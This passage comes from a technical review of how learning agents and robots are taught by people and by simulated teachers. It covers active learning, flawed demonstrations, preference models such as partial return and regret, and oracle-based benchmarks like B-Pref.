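where $c$ is the total distance between the two examples on all the irrelevant features. Two random objects differ by a third on each feature, so with nine irrelevant features $c$ is about 3. Two examples at the boundary leave an error of 50%, no better than guessing. Two at the extremes reduce it to about 44%.

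The gain is small at first, but more examples soon rule out irrelevant features. Any feature can separate the examples when there is one of each kind, but with three of each, an irrelevant feature separates them perfectly by chance only one time in ten. As $c$ shrinks, the best examples move inward. In a typical sequence with ten features, the best pairs are at about 0.94 and 0.06, then 0.82 and 0.18, then 0.70 and 0.30.

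This shows that the habit can be reasonable, but people may follow it for other reasons. Most participants said only that they wanted to begin with clear examples. The robot didn't learn or respond, so they had no chance to change their approach. The theory also doesn't explain the equally common habit of working from one end to the other.

### Learners that choose the questions

In *active learning*, the learner chooses which examples the teacher labels. The teacher then doesn't have to remember what the learner has seen and work out what it still needs, which is the part of teaching people find hardest.

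Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, tried this with nine people and the robot Simon. Simon chose the arrangement on which its remaining rules were most evenly split. It couldn't speak, so it pointed at the piece to replace, looked towards the group of shapes containing the new piece and lit its ears in that piece's colour. Seven people taught this version, and two taught a version that asked no questions.

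Only two of the seven understood the gestures as questions. One answered all of them and taught four concepts perfectly. The other worked out what the robot was doing by the third concept and taught the last two perfectly. The other five misread the gestures, and one of them thought that red ears meant the robot was angry. These five took longer than the people whose robot asked no questions, and their robots learned less accurately. Nearly 30% of their examples gave the robot no new information, compared with 16% in the group without questions. With nine participants these differences could easily be due to chance, but they suggest that asking questions people misunderstand can be worse than asking none.

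Both people who understood the robot's questions wanted more control. One gave extra examples that the robot hadn't requested and was sceptical when it stopped asking. The other found its questions inefficient and wanted to "disobey" it, but sometimes complied out of pity. A teacher who only answers questions can't volunteer what they know or check that the lesson makes sense. But the two people whose robot never asked anything wanted it to participate more.

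Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) suggest a compromise in which the teacher gives two very different positive examples, which people manage fairly well, and the robot then asks about one feature at a time. If both do this correctly, the lesson is still as short as possible.

Active learning also depends on how often people answer and whether their answers are correct. Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2020), in *The Effects of Reluctant and Fallible Users in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, simulated people who skipped up to half of the requested labels or got up to half of them wrong. One task was to recognise physical exercises from wearable sensors. Naive Bayes, which in this version summarises each category by averages, performed better with wrong labels than with missing ones. Support vector machines and nearest neighbours, which rely more on individual examples, performed better with a teacher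 who answered less often but correctly. Whether a designer should press people for an answer or let them skip therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

The simulated mistakes were random, but Tegen and colleagues point out that real people may make more mistakes near the boundary between two categories. An active learner often requests labels for those cases, which may be the ones people label least reliably.

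### Learning from imperfect demonstrations

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which treats every recorded moment as a correct example and trains a policy to make the demonstrated actions likely. Ordinary human behaviour can then cause trouble in several ways:

- **Hesitation.** If someone holds a gripper still above a cup for two seconds while deciding what to do, a system that records ten times a second stores 20 examples of doing nothing there. The policy may learn to hover.
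- **Differing strategies.** If half the demonstrations pass a vase on the left and half on the right, a policy that averages them will head for the vase. Some newer policies can keep the two routes separate.
- **Narrow coverage.** A driver who always stays in the middle of the road never shows how to get back from the edge. The policy makes small errors, drifts towards the edge and has nothing there to copy.

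Skilled demonstrators can make the coverage problem worse because they rarely get into difficulty. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, note that non-experts' demonstrations include recoveries and cover more situations, but typically have faults such as long pauses, shaking, abrupt corrections and repeated attempts.

These faults can make the trained policies worse. Sojib and colleagues trained policies for two simulated tasks, placing a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. One dataset came from six operators of mixed skill and the other from 15 non-experts. They then used a score meant to detect unsteady movement to discard half of the non-experts' demonstrations. The table shows the proportion of successful attempts.

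| Task and input | Mixed-skill operators | Non-experts | Non-experts, best half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can, exact positions | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Nut, exact positions | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Can, camera images | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Nut, camera images | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Discarding the worst demonstrations removed most of the gap when the policy was given the exact positions of the objects, but a large gap remained when it worked from images.

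The score may not measure quite what its name suggests. It adds up the power of the movement at every frequency, fast and slow, and by Parseval's theorem that total depends only on the positions and the length of the recording. Filtering by the score may therefore remove slow demonstrations as much as shaky ones. It still selected useful data, perhaps because people who struggle also take longer.

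Sojib and colleagues also recruited five residents of a retirement facility, four of them aged 79 to 86, to teach a robot arm to open a microwave. The residents had 30 minutes to practise with the controls and then gave 15 to 20 demonstrations each, which the researchers used to adapt a general-purpose robot model. The average success rate was 15% with all of a person's demonstrations and 38% after the researchers removed the worst 40% of them. Removing these demonstrations improved the results for all five people, but the final rates ranged from 15% to 55%.

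Discarding a whole demonstration also discards its good parts, so *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) proposes removing only the poor segments. Corrections address coverage more directly, because the person takes over in the situations where the robot fails. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience corrected a robot that was learning to hang up mugs. Over three rounds, the cumulative share of the work they had to do themselves fell from 16% to 12% for one operator and from 35% to 20% for another, but only from 16% to 15% for the third. Three operators are too few to link these differences to experience.

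### InterPReT: instructions for the structure, demonstrations for the numbers

People can often explain how to do something that they can't do well. The system in *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) learns from both a person's instructions and their demonstrations. A language model turns the typed instructions into a small program that specifies what information the policy should use and how the pieces are connected. The system then fits the program's numerical parameters to the demonstrations.

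Suppose someone asks a car to keep a steady speed. The language model might write

$$\text{accelerator} = w\,(v^* - v)$$

where $v$ is the current speed. The target speed $v^*$ and the strength of the response $w$ are left for the demonstrations to determine. If the driver presses the pedal 20% of the way at a speed of 40 and releases it at 60, then $v^* = 60$ and $w = 0.01$. Two moments of driving settle the matter, much as two objects settled the dividing line, because the instruction has ruled out most other policies. A policy that considers only speed also can't learn to copy an accidental link between the accelerator and, say, a bend in the track.

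The system describes its strategy in plain English, and the person can watch it drive, add or remove instructions and demonstrations, and train it again. Some participants borrowed terms from these descriptions. After reading that the strategy used a variable called "border" to detect sharp corners, one person used "border" in an instruction to define a straight road.

Zhu and colleagues tested InterPReT with 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. Each participant taught a car to drive in a racing game. Seventeen used InterPReT, and the other 17 gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. Everyone practised first, could test the car as often as they liked, and decided when to stop. The table shows InterPReT's advantage in average speed. For comparison, cars in both groups averaged about 50 on the training track.

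| Test | Advantage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training track, normal start | 1.9 | −6.3 to 10.1 |
| Ten unseen tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
| Training track, unusual starts | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Training track, random errors in the controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

The two groups' cars drove about equally well in the conditions they had practised, but InterPReT's cars drove better in unfamiliar ones. InterPReT also used less data, an average of 5,455 recorded items compared with 9,699. If these are time steps, they are about 3.6 and 6.5 minutes of driving. Usability ratings were almost identical. Participants did not foresee the advantage on new tracks, so someone who tests a policy only where they trained it could easily choose the less reliable policy.

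The evidence is limited because the confidence intervals are wide and the policies received exact information about the road instead of camera images. The researchers also excluded one participant whose car did worse than one that only steered left, although a system for the general public would have to cope with such teachers. InterPReT can't yet improve on the demonstrations it is given. If someone says "go fast" but drives slowly, it learns to treat that slow speed as fast.

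### Poor teachers or unsuitable learners

Cakmak and Thomaz acknowledge that the examples people chose may be optimal for some other learner. For instance, a learner that always adopts the narrowest rule that fits can learn the concept of a house from just the two positive examples, because what they have in common is the definition. People can therefore skip the negative examples, which they find so difficult. Even someone who changed the irrelevant features one at a time could teach this learner with four houses.

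People also judge examples by their own idea of similarity. In the polar bear task, several guided teachers chose a panda as a borderline case. That would be a sensible choice when teaching a child, but the classifier compared only colours, so the panda was not a borderline case for it.

Other failures are harder to attribute to the learner. Only 17 of 80 people followed the step-by-step guidance perfectly, although 57 said they had no problem with it. Many lost track of which features they had changed. These slips came from the limits of memory, though an interface that kept earlier examples on the screen would help. Shaky control of a robot arm is also a weakness in the teacher, even if better equipment could reduce it.

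InterPReT provides the most direct comparison of learners, but its two groups also differed in what they could tell the car. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two alternatives on the data from the people who had given instructions. One used a program that the language model had written without the person's instructions. The other used the instructions only to choose the inputs to an ordinary neural network. Both did worse than InterPReT in every test, so the usefulness of the same non-experts' demonstrations depended on the learner. The comparison somewhat favours InterPReT, because these people had watched it learn while choosing their demonstrations and deciding when to stop.

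## Preference comparisons and mistaken models of the teacher

When people teach by preference comparisons, they watch pairs of short clips of an agent and pick the better one from each pair. The algorithm then looks for a reward function that would explain their choices, so its teacher model has to specify what makes a person prefer one clip to another.

### From choices to a reward function

Suppose the algorithm has a provisional reward function that gives each step of a clip some number of points. Most methods turn these points into a prediction with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

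$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the scores of the two clips. If the scores are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being chosen. A clip that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The formula therefore allows for mistakes, which are more likely when the scores are close.

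The algorithm then computes a loss for each pair, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the clip the person chose. If it gave clip A an 88% chance of being chosen, the loss is 0.13 when the person picks A and 2.13 when the person picks B. Training adjusts the reward function to minimise the total loss, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then learns a policy that maximises the resulting reward.

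The formula doesn't specify what a clip's score should be. Most researchers use the *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. This assumes that the person ignores where the clip starts and what is about to happen when it ends.

### Two clips with the same total

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge *regret*, which measures how far a clip departs from the best available behaviour. (Knox is also one of the creators of TAMER.) When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

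$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[R_\sigma + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where $R_\sigma$ is the partial return and $V^*(s)$ is the highest total the agent could still collect from state $s$.

In this example, an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a door, with no discounting. Both clips begin five steps from the door, so the best possible total is −5. In clip A the agent takes two steps towards the door, and in clip B it takes two steps away.

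| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Points during the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Distance from the door at the end | 3 steps | 7 steps |
| Best total still available | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret model uses the same Bradley-Terry formula but assigns a higher probability to the clip with less regret, so it predicts that they will choose clip A 98% of the time.

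The two models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall, ending just before the crash, and another in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The second clip loses points for the scrape, while the first ends before losing any for the crash, so the first has the higher partial return, although most people would surely prefer the second.

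When luck affects the result, the regret model scores the decision rather than the result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. Like COACH, the model measures advantage, but it compares each action with the best possible behaviour instead of the learner's current behaviour. It therefore doesn't account for people who reward a poor learner for improving.

Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from crowdworkers in a grid-world delivery game. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better behaviour. But the model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that this is less true of people with less expertise. A novice may prefer a clip that seems to end in a promising position but does not.

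### When the choices fit opposite goals

Partial return has another weakness, even if people do judge clips that way. Suppose the algorithm adds two points to every step in the door example, so that each step has a reward of +1 instead of −1. Both clips now total +2 instead of −2, but the difference between them is the same, so the prediction is too. This holds for any two clips of equal length. But an agent that earns a point for every step should stay away from the door for ever, so the same choices fit both a reward for reaching the door and a reward for avoiding it.

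Comparisons in which one clip ends early can show whether points have been added to every step. If one clip reaches the door after one step and the other continues for three, an extra two points per step adds two to the first clip's total and six to the second's. Regret avoids the problem because the added points change which behaviour is best, and so change the predicted choices.

Knox and colleagues found a similar gap in choices about risk. A gamble with equal chances of winning 11 points and losing 10 is worth taking, but it would not be if the prize were 9. With either prize, a perfectly consistent person who judges clips by partial return prefers winning to not playing and not playing to losing, so their choices don't show whether the agent should gamble.

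Despite these problems, methods that assume partial return often work well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, the numbers it learns are approximately advantages. In the door example, a step towards the door is worth 0 and a step away is worth −2. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards still goes to the door, and it can learn faster because the reward for each step immediately shows whether the step was right.

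The unknown constant can still cause trouble. If the algorithm learns values that are all 1.5 too high, the agent gains 1.5 for a step towards the door and loses 0.5 for a step away. It then gains a point for each round trip, so it paces back and forth and never goes through the door. This is a positive reward cycle, although no one praised the agent for pacing. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest number. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the most rewarding loop's total reward correctly predicted which would do better.

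Adding the same constant to every action's score doesn't affect an agent that picks the highest-scoring action, because the order stays the same. Knox and colleagues point out that companies fine-tuned ChatGPT and similar language models in much this way, treating each reply as a separate decision and maximising its learned score. This makes sense if the score is an advantage, but it is hard to justify if the score is a reward to add up over a conversation.

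### Fitting people to the model

A mismatch between people and the preference model can be reduced by changing either the model or how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their participants compared clips from the delivery game, in which a van loses points for each move, can collect coins, earns 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. The researchers taught everyone these rewards before asking for comparisons, so they could calculate what each model predicted. The learning algorithm received only the participants' answers.

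In each experiment, a control group answered an ordinary question, while two other groups received help or instructions meant to move their answers towards partial return or regret.

- **Showing the number.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return to 39 people and its regret to 43, while 42 saw neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, and everyone answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" This method isn't practical, because a system that could display the correct reward would have no need to learn it.
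- **Training.** Ten people learned to calculate partial return and ten to calculate the best final score still possible, which ranks clips from the same starting point as regret does. They practised with corrections and then judged 50 pairs each. Ten people in the control group had no such training.
- **Training in another game.** Thirty more people, ten per group, went through the same procedure but then judged clips from an unfamiliar game about a spaceship, with different rewards.
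- **Rewording the question.** Nine people answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and nine in the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"

The table shows how often people chose the clip with the higher partial return or the lower regret. Each cell gives the control group's figure, then the figure for the group the researchers tried to influence. The rows aren't directly comparable because the clips and control questions differed.

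| Method | Choices that fit partial return | Choices that fit regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in another game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All six increases were statistically significant, and neither of the small decreases was. In every control group, regret fitted people's choices better than partial return did. This supports the earlier finding and also means people had less room to move towards regret.

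Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that regret training failed to carry over to the spaceship game because it was tiring. People trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at an average of 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return. The regret group were also less confident that they could work out the quantity they had learned.

A further experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so results now depended on luck as well as decisions. The researchers therefore tested a third model, in which people judge a path by the points collected plus the prospects at the end, however the van got there. To encourage people to judge this way, they asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Choices that fitted the model rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%, which could be due to chance. By another measure,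 the question unintentionally moved people significantly towards regret. The question about decision-making, which was meant to encourage regret, produced fewer choices that fitted it than the control question did (61.2% against 65.9%), though this could also be due to chance. It is hard to predict how people will understand a new wording.

#### Why obedient answers were not enough

The researchers also learned reward functions from subsets of the answers and counted how often the resulting policies were near-optimal. Most of the interventions helped. The clearest exception was training people in partial return. Their answers fit the model much better but led to worse policies than the control group's answers did.

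Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unknown constant. They had generated most of the clips from random moves, and too few pairs had one van reaching its destination early. When they added 50 such pairs, with answers generated from the true rewards, the policies improved for every group. The teachers had followed the rule, but the clips lacked information the algorithm needed. This may not be the whole explanation, because the reworded question about immediate outcomes did improve the learned rewards with largely the same clips.

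Other features of the study make the sizes of the effects uncertain. The significance tests counted every answer separately, although each person gave up to 50, so they probably overstate the evidence from groups of nine or ten people. In the training experiment, the two trained groups also answered a different question from the control group, so the effect of the training cannot be separated from the effect of the wording. The researchers also excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or choosing a clip that ended in disaster, but a system for the general public would have to learn from many such people. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. In the experiment on wording, they removed 33 of 60.

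### Better measurement or different opinions

Training people to suit an algorithm can be a way of agreeing on what a question means. A survey question about income gets more useful answers if it specifies whether to include tax. Similarly, someone who learns to judge a clip only by the points collected in it isn't claiming that the future is unimportant. The algorithm can account for the future by planning with the reward it has learned, as long as it is designed to interpret the person's judgments as leaving the future out.

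There may be no neutral way to ask people for a preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were shaping an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Someone asked "Which path do you prefer?" has to decide whether to judge how the path turned out, how good the decisions were, or what example the path would set for the system.

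However, the participants didn't fully accept the rules they learned. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), people trained on partial return rated their rule 4.2 on average, while those trained on regret rated theirs 6.3. In the spaceship experiment, the averages were 4.8 and 6.6. The instructions for partial return told people not to choose a path just because the van looked likely to score more later, and many would probably have chosen differently without that instruction.

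Training people to judge only immediate outcomes could remove important information. Suppose a robot is carrying a full cup of coffee, and one clip ends just as the cup is about to tip over. An untrained person would probably prefer a clip in which the cup stays steady. Someone with the training might rate the two clips equal, since nothing has spilled in either. The algorithm can still learn that tilting the cup is dangerous if other clips show actual spills, but otherwise the training has removed the only evidence of that danger from the data.

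The study can't show whether training replaces people's opinions, because the experimenters assigned the rewards and participants had little reason to hold views of their own about coins and sheep. A better test would have people teach agents something they care about, with and without the training, and then choose between the agents without knowing which was which. If they preferred the agents they had taught after training, the training would have helped them express what they wanted.

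Asking teachers to judge both outcomes and decisions might lose less information than asking about only one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that a judgement of outcomes shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while a judgement of decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. An algorithm could learn from both if each answer were labelled with the question it belonged to.

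### A score on the screen

People may also disagree with a visible score. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts with a rough, ready-made reward and uses comparisons to learn a correction to it. In most of the tests, a program chose the clip with the higher true reward, but in one, five volunteers taught a simulated robot arm to open a window.

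The volunteers practised briefly, then watched pairs of clips side by side and pressed an arrow key to choose. The researchers allowed 400 comparisons, 20 at a time, and asked the volunteers to avoid ties. The screen showed each clip's total reward above it, and the volunteers could consult this when unsure. With this feedback, the new method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, an established preference-learning algorithm.

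Cao and colleagues show one pair of clips in which the higher-scoring clip looks worse. They report that most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip in comparisons like this, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. They don't say how many such comparisons there were or how often people agreed with the score overall.

The displayed score probably pulled people towards the higher-scoring clip, since in the delivery game a visible score changed people's choices even though no one had told them to use it. Volunteers who chose the lower-scoring clip resisted that pull, which makes their disagreement with the score more convincing. But choices of the higher-scoring clip are weaker evidence of human judgement. When volunteers were unsure and followed the score, they passed information about the true reward to an algorithm that was supposed to learn without it.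 The success with 400 comparisons may therefore overstate how well the method would work with people who can't see a score. The comparison with PEBBLE is less affected if both algorithms received feedback through the same display.

The disagreement also doesn't clearly favor either partial return or regret. The volunteers may have judged how well the arm was doing by the end of the clip, as the regret model would suggest. Or they may have wanted graceful movement, which the written reward doesn't measure. In that case, their choices would still conflict with the reward under a better model of how people compare clips. Random errors, like those the B-Pref benchmark adds to its simulated teachers, would not reproduce a shared dislike of clumsy movement. Measuring how common such disagreements are would require people to judge the same clips as a program, without seeing the scores.

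### How much a wrong model matters

No model of a teacher will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this mathematically for demonstrations. A learner sees what a person does and finds the reward that makes those actions most likely under its model of the person. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities get further from the true ones.

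Their negative result applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. They prove that for any set of demonstrations and any model of the teacher, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. The squared error is more than half the maximum that the range of possible rewards allows.

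Suppose, for example, that a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the learner has to infer whether they want a low or a high number. It sees 0.8 and infers "high". But when this person wants a very low number, they are far more likely to choose exactly 0.8 than any other exact value, although 0.79 and 0.81 remain unlikely. This spike at 0.8 is so narrow that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, so the learner's model of the person can omit it and still be almost perfect. The learner nevertheless infers the wrong answer, because the only demonstration it sees falls on the spike, where 0.8 means that the person wants a low number.

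Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the proof places the strange habit exactly where the data happen to be. They also prove a positive result for better-behaved cases. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the model of it, then on average over possible sets of demonstrations

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

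Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. With $c = 4$, for example, a divergence of 0.02 keeps the average squared error at or below 0.01.

The guarantee assumes that the person's policy and the model are both *strongly log-concave* in the reward. Roughly, if someone becomes less likely to take an action as a reward increases, they must not become more likely to take it again as the reward increases further. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the data distinguish one reward from another, and the guarantee is weak when $c$ is small. The narrow spike violates the assumption, as do some simple navigation problems. The bound also applies only to the reward's parameters, not to behaviour, and a small parameter error can have large effects in a new environment.

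When Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or misjudged how their actions would turn out, small errors in the learner's model of them led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards this human policy, its estimate of the reward improved without any sudden failure. But this was an easy test, because the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

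A bound on small errors is little help if the usual model is far from the truth. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrongly assuming a person to be rational apart from random mistakes hurt learning much more than the person's irrationality did. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes foresight infers that the distant reward can't be much better. A learner that accounts for the short-sightedness would not infer this.

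These results come from demonstrations and may not apply directly to comparisons. Hong and colleagues assume that the data are enough to identify a single true reward. Equal-length clips judged by partial return don't meet this condition, since the same choices fit a reward of −1 per step and a reward of +1. Even with a perfect model of the teacher, the agent could not learn from these clips whether to go through the door. It would need a comparison in which one clip reaches the door first.

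## Simulated teachers and how they are built

The most common simulated teacher is a *perfect oracle*, which answers immediately and is always correct by a fixed standard. Researchers usually derive its answers from either a policy that already does the task well or the reward written into the test environment.

### Oracles made from a trained policy

Suppose a researcher wants a program to press "good" or "bad" for an agent that is learning to reach a door in a grid world. The researcher can build it in four steps:

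1. Train a separate agent on the environment's own reward until it reliably takes a shortest route to the door.
2. Stop its training and keep its policy as the standard.
3. Start the real learner from scratch and, after each of its moves, look up what the trained agent would have done in the same cell.
4. Return +1 if the two moves match and −1 if they differ.

If the learner moves down when the trained agent would have moved right, the program returns −1 before the next move. It gives feedback on every move, always by the same standard.

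An oracle that approves only a trained agent's moves can be stricter than a person. If the door is two cells up and two cells to the right, six routes are equally short, but the trained agent may always follow the same one. The oracle will then punish the learner for taking a route that starts differently, while a person would probably accept all six.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* adds errors to an oracle of this kind. Its four simulated trainers answer correctly 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. A learner would do better to reverse the last trainer's answers, since most of them are wrong.

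### Oracles made from a reward

For preference comparisons, the program adds up the ground-truth reward in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. Suppose clip A earns 3, 2 and 1 points in its three steps, and clip B earns 1, 2 and 2. The totals are 6 and 5, so the program picks A. The learner receives only this choice, not the totals.

Researchers can produce other signals from the same reward. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the program rates a clip by comparing its total reward with fixed boundaries between rating classes. If the boundaries were 4 and 8, both clips would get the middle rating. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) compares two actions in the same state by how good each would be if the agent behaved perfectly afterwards. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), the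 reward depends on earlier events that the current state doesn't reveal. This imitates a person who watched the whole clip and remembers how it began.

An oracle that reads the reward directly can also detect differences that no viewer could see. It will pick a clip with a total reward of 5.001 over one with 5.000 as reliably as it picks one with 50 over one with 5, even if the first two look identical.

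### Why researchers simulate teachers

Experiments with people take a lot of money and time. In one study described below, 24 people each received $35 for a session of about an hour and a half. The study paid them $840 in total and took about 36 hours of their time, for eight hours of feedback. Many algorithms need far more feedback than that. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested five preference-learning algorithms ten times each, and its most demanding setting used 80,000 comparisons per run. If a person took five seconds over each comparison, the 50 runs in that setting would need more than 5,500 hours of work.

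A program also makes large datasets easy to generate and share. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared every possible pair from sets of up to 324 recorded attempts. The largest set gives 52,326 pairs, and anyone with the same recordings and reward can reproduce every answer.

To find out which part of an algorithm is responsible for a result, researchers can remove one part and run the test again with exactly the same simulated teacher. They can't do this with people, because a second group would differ from the first, and the original group would have had practice.

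Studies with people usually need approval from an ethics board and consent from each participant. These protections are important but take time, whereas a researcher can test a small change to an algorithm in simulation the same afternoon.

Finally, researchers know a simulated teacher's true reward function, so they can check an agent against it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref* that this isn't possible with a person, whose true reward function researchers can't access directly. With a simulated teacher, they can divide the score of an agent trained on the teacher's comparisons by the score of an agent trained directly on the true reward. If the first agent earns 720 points and the second earns 900, the result is 0.8, which means that training on comparisons recovered most of the possible performance.

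Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, argue that synthetic feedback should be a core part of evaluation because it makes comparisons between methods cheap, consistent and fair. They also argue that it isn't enough, because it leaves out fatigue, distraction, delay and disagreement, and because it requires a ground-truth reward, which is generally missing from the practical tasks where human feedback is most useful.

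### How common they are

Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, reviewed 18 papers on robots that learn from human feedback:

| Source of feedback | Papers |
|---|---|
| Simulated teachers only | 3 |
| People only | 5 |
| Both | 10 |

Thirteen of the 18 papers therefore used oracles, all based on either a trained policy or ground-truth knowledge of the task. Most of these oracles made no errors, but one paper added a second oracle with an error rate of 32.7% to represent a non-expert. Eleven of the 18 papers acknowledged that people and oracles give feedback differently, but each discussed only one or two differences.

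The sample is too small and selective to show how common oracles are in the field. Thirteen of the 18 papers came from three robotics conferences between 2020 and 2022, and the researchers chose the other five as foundational work, including TAMER, COACH and policy shaping. One of the conferences is devoted to human-robot interaction, where reviewers are likely to expect experiments with people. Fifteen of the 18 papers included people, a much larger share than in the broader review of preference-based methods mentioned earlier. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) also describes the perfect oracle as the usual choice in research on preferences.

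### Adding human failings one at a time

B-Pref is a benchmark, a shared set of tests for comparing algorithms. It includes a two-legged and a four-legged simulated robot that learn to walk, and two tasks for a robot arm. Lee and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had tested their methods on perfect oracles, and built five imperfect teachers by changing the oracle in one way at a time.

Two of the changes use a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings:

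$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta S_A}}{e^{\beta S_A}+e^{\beta S_B}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps. The setting $\beta$ controls how consistently the teacher picks the higher-scoring clip. When $\beta$ is 0, the teacher chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the teacher approaches the perfect oracle. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of earlier steps. The table shows how each teacher would compare clip A, with rewards 3, 2 and 1, and clip B, with rewards 1, 2 and 2.

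| Teacher | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | Picks the higher total | A, by 6 to 5 |
| Random choice | Follows the formula with $\beta = 1$ | A about 73% of the time |
| Short memory | Gives later steps more weight, here with $\gamma = 0.5$ | B, by 3.25 to 2.75 |
| Skipped questions | Doesn't answer if both totals are below a threshold | No answer if the threshold is 7 |
| Ties | Calls the clips equal if their totals differ by less than a threshold | A tie if the threshold is 2 |
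| Mistakes | Picks the higher total, then reverses 10% of its answers | A 90% of the time |

The short-memory teacher multiplies the first reward by 0.25, the second by 0.5 and the third by 1. Clip A scores 0.75 + 1 + 1 = 2.75, and clip B scores 0.25 + 1 + 2 = 3.25. B-Pref uses a milder discount of 0.9, which would leave A ahead by 5.23 to 4.61. But its clips last 25 or 50 steps, so the earliest rewards are still heavily discounted. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

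The effect of $\beta$ depends on the units of the reward. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, the totals would be 60 and 50, and the random-choice teacher would pick A more than 99.9% of the time. The same value of $\beta$ can therefore describe a careless teacher in one task and an almost perfect one in another.

Fixed thresholds for skips and ties would have the same problem, so Lee and colleagues set them at 10% of the agent's current average reward for a clip of that length. If the agent earns 500 points in 1,000 steps, it averages 25 points in a 50-step clip, and the threshold is 2.5. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so the simulated teacher begins to skip clips that it would have judged before. People's expectations also rise during training, but this rule is meant to handle different reward scales and isn't based on measurements of people.

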